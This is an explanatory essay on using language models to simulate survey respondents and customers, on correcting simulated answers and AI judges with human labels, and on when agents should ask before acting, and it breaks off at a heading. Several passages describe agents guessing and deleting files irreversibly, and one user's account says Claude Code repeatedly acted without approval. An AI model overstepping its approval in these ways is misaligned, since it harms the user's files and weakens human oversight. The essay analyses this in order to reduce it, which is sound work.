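Simulating people from their demographics was only about 1 percentage point more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer, while simulating them from an interview was 10 points more accurate. Studies often divide a simulation's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers. The interview-based simulation scores 87 percent on that measure, but always giving the most common answer already scores 75 percent.

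The interviews contained direct answers to about one question in ten and enough information for the model to guess at about four in ten more. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Even with only a random fifth of the transcript, the model scored 67.1 percent.

The interviews didn't improve predictions in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for predictions from demographics, 0.29 for predictions from interviews and surveys, and 0.28 for predicting the average choice for everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how those values affect their behaviour when money is at stake. A machine that learned only from what people say about themselves would have the same difficulty.

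### Too little variety

A simulated population can have the right average opinion and still contain too little disagreement. In one test from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a model answered A in all 200 separate responses. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it correctly put 70 percent on A and 30 percent on B.

Using those 200 answers as preference labels would badly mislead a reward model. Under noisy rationality, a 70–30 split means a difference in value of 0.85, as with the cake. If all 200 answers are identical, a larger difference always fits better, so training would keep pushing the two scores apart.

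Giving the model much more information about each person doesn't reliably make its answers as varied as real people's. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then compared 1,784 people with their twins in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the outcomes. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own.

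Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as 100 percent minus the average gap between the simulated and real answers, as a share of the scale. The twins scored 74.8 percent, simulations given only demographics scored 74.6, and those given nothing scored 73.4. Random answers scored 62.9. The twins were somewhat better at ranking people, with an average correlation of 0.20 between their answers and the real ones, compared with 0.15 for the demographic simulations. For example, if two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4, the demographic simulations might both answer 3, while the twins might answer 3 and 5. All four simulated answers are off by 1, but the twins get the order right.

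Park and colleagues' newer simulations did better. Those given interviews and surveys matched the real person's answers on 73 percent of questions and an uninformed simulation's answers on 64 percent. Their answers varied 87 percent as much as real people's, up from 70 percent with demographics alone. The two studies used different models, records and questions, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the improvement. A newer model alone is not enough. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared fast and slow ways of generating a sample with GPT-5.4 and found that both produced samples that differed meaningfully from real people.

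Low variety in the simulated answers also makes experimental effects look larger, because researchers usually measure an effect relative to the spread of answers. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, demographic simulations overstated effects by a median factor of 8.2, and the best-informed simulations overstated them by 4.9. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so a researcher who planned a study using an estimate 4.9 times too large would recruit about a twenty-fourth of the people needed.

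### Unfamiliar people and unfamiliar questions

Simulations can be accurate on average but poor for particular groups. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. In Park and colleagues' study, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups fell from 6.9 points with demographics to 2.7 with interviews and surveys. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and interviews on their own widened the gap by race. Asking more about each person can therefore make accuracy more equal, but researchers have to check the results for each group.

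New experiments are a harder test of simulated people than well-known ones. People tend to keep a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a newly designed one. The researchers suspect that the classic result was in the training data. If so, the twins were repeating what psychologists had written about people, and testing them only on well-known experiments would have overstated their accuracy.

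The twins also had near-perfect knowledge where people made mistakes, and they tended to give socially desirable answers. They accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than the people did, so a company that used them to test such a system would get a more favourable answer than its applicants would give. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites evidence that bias grows as researchers add more AI-written detail to the descriptions.

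Researchers who simulate survey respondents with a language model must choose the model, its settings, how much to tell it about each person and how to present the answer scale. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines these four choices. With three options for each, researchers could produce 81 versions of the same survey, and without real answers they could not tell which to believe.

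### Customers who are too easy to please

Developers of AI agents use simulated people in conversation as well as in surveys. In τ-bench, a widely used test, a language model plays a customer with an assigned goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent has to help the customer while following company policy, and a program checks whether the final booking records are correct.

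In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The same agent succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent of the time with simulators.

Simulated customers tended to volunteer everything the agent needed and to stay polite when it made mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 percent of messages were polite and 1 percent were short, compared with 15 percent and 29 percent of messages from people. A real customer might just say they need help with a return. An agent tested on simulated customers rarely has to ask for missing details.

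The simulators also rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1 rated it much higher on human-likeness and higher on willingness to use it again, though slightly lower on task success. The program's check could not replace customers' opinions either. People rated 71 percent of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and a third of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful.

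More capable models didn't reliably simulate customers more realistically. When Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to copy the human habits they had found, some of its behaviour became more lifelike, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The human comparison is also limited because the participants were playing a role. Someone whose own flight was at stake would probably be less patient.

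Developers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria did the retail tasks. Simulated customers made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones, and changing the simulator could shift the agent's success rate by 9 points. Simulated customers were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an agent tuned on them might serve those customers worst without its developers noticing.

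### What simulation is good for

Simulation is much cheaper than asking people. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) had TikTok comments labelled for hate speech, at a cost of $0.083 per human label and about $0.001 per GPT-5.2 label. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. Once a person's responses are recorded, a simulation can answer new questions overnight and as often as a researcher likes. Researchers can also give it scenarios that would distress or endanger a person.

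Simulated respondents are cheap, which is most useful when a wrong answer does little harm. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) uses simulated answers to test a disaster-preparedness questionnaire before sending it out. The test can reveal questions that are confusing or that everybody answers the same way, and the researchers keep the simulated answers out of the final data. Zhou and colleagues likewise recommend simulated customers for broad, repeatable comparisons of agents, with people checking a smaller set of tasks.

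The price advantage of simulated respondents can be misleading when their result will be used on its own. The average answer from Peng and colleagues' twins was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average. The researchers calculate that this is about as accurate as asking ten people. Using a thousand twins would not make the average more accurate, because they share the model's error.

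### Correcting simulated answers with real ones

A researcher can keep the large simulated sample and use a small number of real answers to measure how far off the simulated ones are. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) sets out a method for doing this with any predictive model. For averages, the method matches an estimator that survey statisticians already used.

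Suppose a model predicts that 70 percent of 10,000 people approve of a policy. A researcher also asks another 200 people, drawn at random from the same population. The model predicted 72 percent approval among them, but only 60 percent approved. It therefore overstated approval by 12 points, and the corrected estimate is

70 − (72 − 60) = 58 percent

Without the correction, the researcher would treat the predictions as 10,000 real answers and report 70 percent, give or take 0.9 points. The researcher would be too confident in that estimate, as in the example of the thousand evenings of cake.

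The 95 percent margin of error for the corrected estimate is

1.96 · √[Var(prediction − answer)/n + Var(prediction)/N]

where n is the number of people asked and N the number of further predictions. Since N is so large, the second term hardly matters. The precision depends mainly on how much the prediction errors vary among the 200. If the model were exactly 12 points too high for everyone, as it could be on a numerical scale, the errors wouldn't vary at all and a few people would be enough to correct it.

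With yes-or-no answers, the same 12-point overstatement can come from very different sets of mistakes. All three models below give a corrected estimate of 58 percent.

| Wrongly predicted to approve, of 200 | Wrongly predicted to disapprove, of 200 | Margin of error | People to ask for a margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 2 | 5.0 points | about 590 |
| 34 | 10 | 6.3 points | about 960 |
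| 60 | 36 | 9.5 points | about 2,180 |
| No predictions used | No predictions used | 6.8 points | about 1,020 |

The second model is correct for 78 percent of people, but it saves the researcher only about 60 interviews out of 1,020. The third is worse than no model because its errors vary more than the answers do. Giving the predictions less weight would limit the harm to the estimate. It can also improve the results from a decent model. With a weight of 0.6, the second model's margin of error falls from 6.3 points to 5.8.

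Simulating a million people instead of 10,000 would leave the second model's margin at 6.3 points, while asking 400 real people instead of 200 would cut it to 4.5. A sensible researcher would first ask a few dozen people, see how much the prediction errors vary, and use that to work out how many more to ask. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) applies this kind of correction to surveys. When a survey has several questions, the total variance is lowest if each gets respondents in proportion to the standard deviation of its prediction errors, so the questions the model predicts least consistently need the most people.

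Angelopoulos and colleagues' method requires no assumptions about how the model works, so using it is much safer than trusting the model. But the basic version assumes that the people asked are a random sample of the population. If only the most agreeable people respond, the correction will be wrong. The correction also applies only to the average it was calculated for. A minority that makes up a tenth of the population would supply about 20 of the 200 respondents, and the second model's margin for that group would be about 20 points. If people misreport what they want, the method will reproduce their misreporting.

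### Sharing comparisons between people and an AI judge

Training data needs a label for each comparison, so a corrected average isn't enough. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an AI judge writes out its reasoning about two replies, and a program then reads off the probabilities the judge gives to "1" and "2" as the better reply. Developers can use these preferences to train a reward model, just as they would use people's preferences.

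Some checks of AI judges are favourable. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), four people judged 250 pairs of replies and favoured the same training method as the AI judge in all six comparisons. Picking the better method is easier than labelling each pair correctly, because errors on single pairs can cancel out. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists errors that don't cancel, such as favouring a reply because of its position or changing the verdict when the prompt changes.

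Adding LLM judges helps less than adding independent judges would, because LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) discusses how correlated errors reduce a large panel to the equivalent of a few independent votes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, 32 judges are equivalent to 32/(1 + 31 × 0.5), or about 2, independent ones.

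A developer can instead let the judge label the easy comparisons and send the rest to people. This requires knowing when the judge is likely to be right, and the judge's own confidence is a poor guide. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found that GPT-4 and weaker models all overestimated how often people would agree with them. They therefore prompted the judge several times with examples from different human annotators, and used the agreement between these simulated annotators to measure its confidence. They used 500 comparisons with human labels to find how confident the judge had to be before its labels could be trusted.

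Jung and colleagues' method aimed for 90 percent agreement with people when comparing summaries. It met that target in 91 percent of test runs but left 44 percent of the comparisons unjudged. Using GPT-4's own confidence without correction left only 10 percent unjudged but met the target in just 42 percent of runs. On conversations with chatbots, the method reached its target of 80 percent agreement while judging 79 percent of the comparisons. Cheap models handled most of these, and the system passed a comparison to a stronger model only when they were unsure.

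At the prices in the hate-speech study, human labels for 10,000 comparisons would cost $830. If a judge labelled 80 percent of them, the total would be about $216, including 500 human labels to set the threshold.

The human labels can also improve the judge's work. *RLTHF* (2025) has a language model label everything, uses a reward model to find the pairs most likely to be mislabelled, and has people correct those. It claims to match the quality of full human labelling while saving most of the human effort. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a similar division of labour to curate 26 million comparisons. In a test of one round, filtering new data with AI judges alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, which may have been chance, while human filtering improved it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar examples labelled by people added 0.9 points to their unaided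 result.

How the people worked also mattered. When they saw only the conversation and the two replies, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. When they also had guidelines, and search engines and AI tools to check facts and run code, their labels improved it by 3.2 points. Human labels therefore had an advantage in this study largely because people were given the means to check the work, which the evaluators misled by trained language models mostly lacked.

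Routing by confidence can fail in the same way as the robot that cleared its owner's papers without asking. If a judge is confidently wrong about some kind of reply, no person checks those comparisons. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) therefore sends people the cases on which independent models disagree, but this misses mistakes that all the models make.

A developer can find such mistakes by having people label a random sample of the comparisons the judge labelled with high confidence. At $0.083 each, 200 checks would cost about $17. If people disagreed with the judge on 30 of them, its error rate on confident labels would be about 15 percent, give or take 5 points. The developer could also use these 200 answers to correct any average calculated from the judge's confident labels. The checkers shouldn't see the judge's label first. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites evidence that annotators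 who see an AI's label tend to defer to it.

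## Assistants that must ask or guess

An AI judge that labels training data can pass doubtful cases to paid annotators, but an assistant can only ask the person it is working for, who is usually busy with something else and may think the instruction was clear. Assistants built on language models now edit files, run programs and send messages, so a wrong guess can do more damage than a useless reply would.

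### Three ways to clean up a folder

Suppose someone tells an assistant to "clean up this folder", which could mean sorting the files into subfolders, moving the old ones to an archive, or deleting the ones they no longer need. Doing the right job saves the person 10 minutes. If the person wanted something else, sorting the files wastes 2 minutes, archiving them wastes 5, and deleting them wastes 200 if they are gone for good but only 5 if the person can restore them from a recycle bin. Asking takes 3 minutes of the person's time and gets a correct answer, so it saves 10 − 3 = 7 minutes overall.

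| | Probably wants sorting (60% sort, 30% archive, 10% delete), no recycle bin | Probably wants deletion (5% sort, 5% archive, 90% delete), no recycle bin | Probably wants deletion, with a recycle bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | 5.2 | −1.4 | −1.4 |
| Archive | −0.5 | −4.3 | −4.3 |
| Delete | −179 | −11 | 8.5 |
| Ask first | 7 | 7 | 7 |

When the person probably wants sorting, the assistant should ask, but only because an interruption is a fairly small loss to them. If they were in a meeting and an interruption counted as a loss of 6, asking would be worth 4 and the assistant should start sorting. When the person probably wants deletion and there is no recycle bin, the assistant should ask even though it is 90 percent sure, because a wrong guess could lose them 200 minutes. If there is a recycle bin, it should go ahead without asking, even though it is still only 90 percent sure.

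A rule based only on confidence would therefore fail. An assistant that asked only when it was less than 80 percent sure would permanently delete the files without asking.

*LHAW* (2026), which studies agents working from incomplete instructions, lists three drawbacks of asking a question. The person has to switch their attention, the work has to wait for a reply, and too many questions reduce the person's trust. The agent can often avoid these problems by looking for the answer itself first. For example, an agent unsure what to do with a folder can open it without interrupting the person, and finding 400 temporary files from a crashed program would leave little doubt about what to do.

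### Noticing that something is missing

An assistant can't decide whether to ask a question unless it notices that it lacks information. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on 500 real software problems. The researchers had GPT-4o write a shorter version of each problem that left out details such as error messages and code. GPT-4o also played the user, answering only from the full description. Each agent received either the full or the short version, and the researchers recorded whether it asked anything in its first three turns.

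The neutral prompt told the agents that they could ask if anything was unclear, while the strong prompt told them that asking was critical to success.

| | Missed gaps, neutral prompt | Needless questions, neutral prompt | Missed gaps, strong prompt | Needless questions, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
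| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both counts with the strong prompt. Llama asked about almost everything, even when nothing was missing, and Qwen never asked.

In the experiment the two versions were equally common, but needless questions matter more when most requests are complete. If 20 of 100 requests lacked something important, Claude Sonnet 3.5 with the strong prompt would ask questions about 18 of those 20 and 29 of the 80 complete requests. Claude Sonnet 4 would ask about 16 of the incomplete requests and 2 of the complete ones.

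Answers helped considerably when the agents got them. In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask. Claude Sonnet 4 then did 89 percent as well on the short versions as on the full ones, compared with 59 percent for Deepseek and 54 percent for Llama. Claude Sonnet 4 took more steps with the answers, an average of 75 compared with 65 without them.

Asking more questions didn't reliably help. Qwen asked roughly six questions per problem and Claude Sonnet 4 roughly four, yet they obtained nearly the same amount of information. Claude looked through the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Deepseek often asked about technical details that a user wouldn't know. When Qwen asked which files to change, it tended to search for them again anyway, and it solved slightly fewer of those problems than of the others.

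The short versions left out more information than real users usually do, and the simulated user was probably more cooperative than a real one. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be better at detecting missing information.

### When an answer comes too late

The value of a question also depends on how much work the agent has already done. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. They reason that

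VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) · (1 − C(t))

where VOI(t) is the value of an answer at time t and C(t) is the share of the actions so far that depended on the missing detail. If an answer at the start would have raised the chance of success by 40 points, and half the actions depended on it, an answer now can add at most 20. The goal of a task affects almost every action, so C should rise quickly when the goal is missing. A missing data source affects only the steps that use the data.

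To test this, Gulati and colleagues took 84 tasks that were each missing a piece of information and supplied it at fixed points, in a message that appeared to come from the user. The agents couldn't ask for it. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on a set of tasks that required software tools.

| When the agent got the information | Goal missing | Data source missing |
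|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal helped almost as much when it was given 10 percent of the way through a task as at the start, but by 70 percent it was useless. Information about data sources had lost most of its benefit on these tasks by 30 percent, although Gulati and colleagues describe it as useful until about halfway. Their claim that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none is too strong. On a set of code repairs, supplying a missing rule 90 percent of the way through still raised success from 56 to 68 percent. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

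Gulati and colleagues then gave three models a way to ask questions and ran 100 sessions with each, all with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came 43 percent of the way through a session for GPT-5.2 and 50 percent for Claude, too late to be much use if the goal was missing. The paper calls GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, but asking in 52 percent of sessions doesn't show that it asked too often, because every instruction was incomplete. Some tasks could succeed without the missing information, so the right rate was probably below 100 percent, but nobody measured whether it was below 52 percent.

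Most tests of this kind use small functions or repairs to existing programs. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) tests agents that build a whole program from scratch, where a missing requirement can affect the program's architecture and its connections to other software. An agent that learns of the requirement late could have to rebuild most of the program.

### Why ratings of single replies favour guessing

The usual way of training language models may encourage them to guess. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) points out that raters normally compare two possible next replies without seeing how the conversation continues. A complete answer looks more helpful than a question, even if it rests on a guess about what the user meant.

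Suppose ten people ask when the football season starts, and six mean American football and four mean soccer. A direct answer about American football satisfies six of them, while asking which sport they mean doesn't yet satisfy anyone. A reward model trained on their ratings would therefore probably favour the direct answer.

Zhang and colleagues propose letting each rater answer the model's clarifying question and see its next reply before choosing between the question and a direct answer. If that reply is right for nine of ten people and the direct answer is right for six, the question wins. If both work for the same number of people, the direct answer wins, which discourages needless questions. But this tie-break barely penalises interruptions, since a question would still win if it helped only one more person in a thousand. For an assistant that handles files, the score would also need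 to subtract a realistic penalty for each question.

The researchers tested the method on short factual questions, using models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and simulated users who each had one definite answer in mind. The gains were modest. F1, which measures how well a model's answers match the ones users expected, rose by 4 to 5 percent over standard training, and the models' accuracy in deciding when to ask rose by 3 percent.

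### A shared goal that only the person knows

Instead of rating separate replies, developers can train an assistant on the result of the whole collaboration. In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and share a reward function, but only the person knows the goal it depends on. Both try to maximise

J = E[Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the environment at step t, aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ are the person's and the machine's actions, γ is the discount factor and θ is the goal. The off-switch game is a very small example. If the machine can speak, asking a question is one of its possible actions, and it helps only by improving later rewards. The machine also has no reason to trick the person into approving, because its reward depends on the real goal instead of a rating.

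*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier experiments used fewer than 20. Its assistant helps someone build a house in a version of the block-building game Minecraft, but cannot see the plan. Each block that either of them places or removes correctly earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1. An assistant that is right with probability p gains p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points per block on average, so it should act only if it is more than 50 percent sure.

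A standard reinforcement-learning method failed at this task. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a network to predict both the house plan and the person's next move. Their program, AssistanceZero, uses these predictions to look ahead with a search method adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero. Working with a simulated person, it built 27 percent of the house, compared with 7 percent for the best version of the standard method, and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158.

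The researchers needed a model of how a person behaves to train the assistant. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared several models with what those people did.

| Behavioural model | Error in predicting people's moves | House completed in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate noisy rationality | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planning by AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded people | 1.89 | 41% |
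| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The noisy-rationality model was the worst predictor and built much faster than people do. The imitation model predicted single moves best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which came close to people in both respects.

They then tested AssistanceZero with real people. Each participant built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human. On a 5-point scale of helpfulness, AssistanceZero scored 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and the expert 4.0. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall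 too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

This is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from behaviour when its model of people comes partly from real behaviour. We can learn little from it about asking, because the assistant could only move and place or break blocks. The participants also had a plan to follow, so they knew exactly what they wanted.

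Laidlaw and colleagues suggest applying the method to chat assistants, with one language model playing a user who has a task and another judging whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask about tasks too complex to describe in a message or two. But it would learn how many questions to ask by training with simulated users, and simulated customers tend to volunteer details that real ones leave out. Unless the simulation improved, the assistant might learn to ask too few questions.

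### What developers tell their models

Developers also give their models written guidance on when to ask. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) warns of an assistant that deletes files when told to "clean up my desktop". It says the assistant should identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions as appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent should fill in missing details on its own while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

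Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* tells Claude to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but also says that asking more than necessary on simple tasks makes Claude annoying and less useful. It tells Claude to avoid actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if the user requests them. When the right response is unclear, Anthropic suggests imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and choosing the best policy for all of them. If 600 wanted their folders sorted, 300 wanted old files archived and 100 wanted files deleted, permanent deletion would suit 100 people and harm 900.

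Both companies' guidance fits the calculation for the folder, since it calls for more caution where mistakes are serious. But neither company gives numbers for how bad an interruption or a mistake would be, so the model has to estimate both.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes training Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause instead of assuming. The aim is for Claude to distinguish missing information it can find through research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can answer.

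A product's own instructions can discourage an assistant from asking. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco complains that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, repeatedly did things the user hadn't approved. When Milco asked why, the agent produced a passage that it attributed to its system prompt, the standing instructions that come with the product. According to the passage, the user wasn't watching and couldn't answer questions mid-task. This is one user's account, and it relies on the agent's own report. If the passage is genuine, it gives the agent a strong reason not to ask questions, because any question would seem to stop the work until somebody came back.

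### How often agents ask in practice

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to a summary by CFA UK. Anthropic reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. Claude's most common reason for stopping, at 35 percent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026).

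It makes sense for an agent to ask more on harder tasks, but the figures don't show how many of its questions were unnecessary, or how often it guessed when it should have asked. Vijayvargiya and colleagues could count both kinds of error because they had removed the missing information themselves, whereas nobody has a complete version of an ordinary user's instruction to compare with.

### Questions that people stop reading

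Frequent questions may also make people careless. Claude Code requires users to approve each action by default, and Anthropic acknowledges that people sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. The Decoder also reports that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40 percent.

That rise could reflect tiredness or trust. The rate at which users interrupt the agent also rises with experience, from 5 to about 9 percent, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Experienced users therefore seem to supervise differently rather than just pay less attention. These figures don't show how many approvals people give without reading, so we can't judge from them how serious the problem is.

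The folder example shows why it matters. Suppose the assistant is 90 percent sure that the person wants the files deleted, there is no recycle bin, and it asks "Shall I delete them?" A person who reads the question will prevent a mistake, while one who clicks "yes" out of habit won't. If a share c of people click without reading, asking is worth

7(1 − c) − 14c = 7 − 21c

When more than a third of people say "yes" out of habit, the assistant would do better to leave the folder alone than to ask. It could reduce the risk by asking whether to sort, archive or delete, since a habitual "yes" doesn't answer that question.

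Another remedy is to ask several questions at once. If each interruption takes up 3 minutes and each answer takes another half a minute, five separate questions take 17.5 minutes, but five in one message take 5.5. Claude Code's Plan Mode similarly shows the user the whole plan to review, edit and approve before the agent acts, and the user can still step in later. This suits questions about the goal, whose answers quickly become less useful. It works less well for problems that the agent discovers only after opening the files, and people may skim a long plan.

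The assistant could also state its assumption and carry on, with a message such as "I'll sort these into subfolders by project." According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version of OpenAI's document included stating assumptions among its guidelines. Stating the assumption avoids the wait for a reply, but the person has to see the message in time to object. If the assistant treats silence as agreement, it repeats the mistake of the household robot whose owner was out.

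Finally, the assistant can take steps that the person can undo. Moving the files to a recycle bin was worth 8.5 in the example, compared with 7 for asking, but that assumed the person would notice any mistake before the bin was emptied. If they miss a share q of mistakes, and each missed mistake loses them the full 200 minutes, the value falls to 8.5 − 19.5q. Asking is then better once q exceeds about 8 percent. The person is less likely to miss a mistake if the assistant lists what it moved and explains how to restore it. The assistant can also leave the bin full until the person returns, and then ask whether to empty it.

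## When the question shapes the preference

An assistant that asks whether to sort, archive or delete a folder of old files assumes the person already has a preference and only has to report it. That assumption is usually fair in this case, but experiments on gambling show that the same person can give opposite answers to two reasonable questions about the same two options.

### Two bets worth the same

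In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic built pairs of bets with nearly equal expected values. This is one of the pairs.

| | If you win | If you lose | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier bet | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

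In the first experiment, 173 male students chose which bet in each such pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw each bet by itself, imagined owning a ticket to play it, and named the lowest price they would accept for the ticket. Nobody gambled for real. The table shows how their choices compared with their prices for six pairs.

| | Higher price on the safer bet | Higher price on the riskier bet |
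|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83 percent of those cases they then put a higher price on the riskier one. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. The students rarely chose the riskier bet and then put a higher price on the safer one.

The students weren't simply indifferent. When they rated the strength of each preference from 1 to 4, the choices they later reversed averaged 3.10 and the choices of the safer bet that they stuck to averaged 3.06. Carelessness doesn't explain the pattern either. Suppose each student has one true preference, a share p of them truly prefer the safer bet, and slips in choosing and in pricing are independent. If a and b are the top row of the table and c and d the bottom row, then

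p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / [(a + d) − (b + c)]

The right-hand side is about 0.29 for this experiment, which is impossible because a share multiplied by its complement can't exceed 0.25. Lichtenstein and Slovic also got impossible values in their other two experiments.

They attribute the reversals to how people work out a price. Someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount they could win and adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. On average, the students priced the safer bets 7 cents below their expected value and the riskier ones $3.56 above it. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this account. The difference in possible losses strongly affected which bet people chose but not the prices they gave, while the ratio between the prizes affected their prices but not their choices.

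A person whose preferences reverse can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose they prefer the safer bet but value it at $3.90 and the riskier one at $7.50. An experimenter can sell them the riskier bet for $7.50, let them swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for $3.90. The person has then lost $3.60 and holds neither bet, so the experimenter can repeat the cycle.

### In a casino, and among economists

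Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested 14 students individually, with careful instructions, three rounds of questions and real winnings. In 56 percent of the cases where the students chose the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the other one. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student had chosen a near-certain win of 400 points all three times and had priced it at 400 each time. He had priced its rival, which had 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600, at 500, 650 and 550.

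*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where a professional dealer ran the game. The 44 people who completed it, including seven dealers, played with their own money, using chips worth 5 to 25 cents. They chose the safer of two favourable bets 229 times and priced the riskier one higher in 185 of those cases, or 81 percent. Players also reversed their preferences on unfavourable bets, where a taste for gambling would have made reversals less likely.

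Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. They checked 13 possible flaws, including the possibility that people behaved differently because psychologists were running the experiments, and the reversals persisted. Other economists raised the stakes or put the cash on the desk and got much the same result.

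Markets had more effect. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people bid for bets in an auction, and after five rounds their bids generally agreed with their choices. Collins and James (2015) point out that replacing individual pricing with a market also changes the setting in which people decide, so the improvement may not come from repetition alone. *Preference Reversals* (2010) describes a vigorous debate over whether monetary incentives make people's choices consistent.

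The auction results can be interpreted in two ways. Practice may have helped people discover what the bets had been worth to them all along, or the market may have led them to form one consistent value where they previously had none. Either way, a machine that asked only once would have recorded an answer that the person later gave up.

### Opposite inferences from two direct questions

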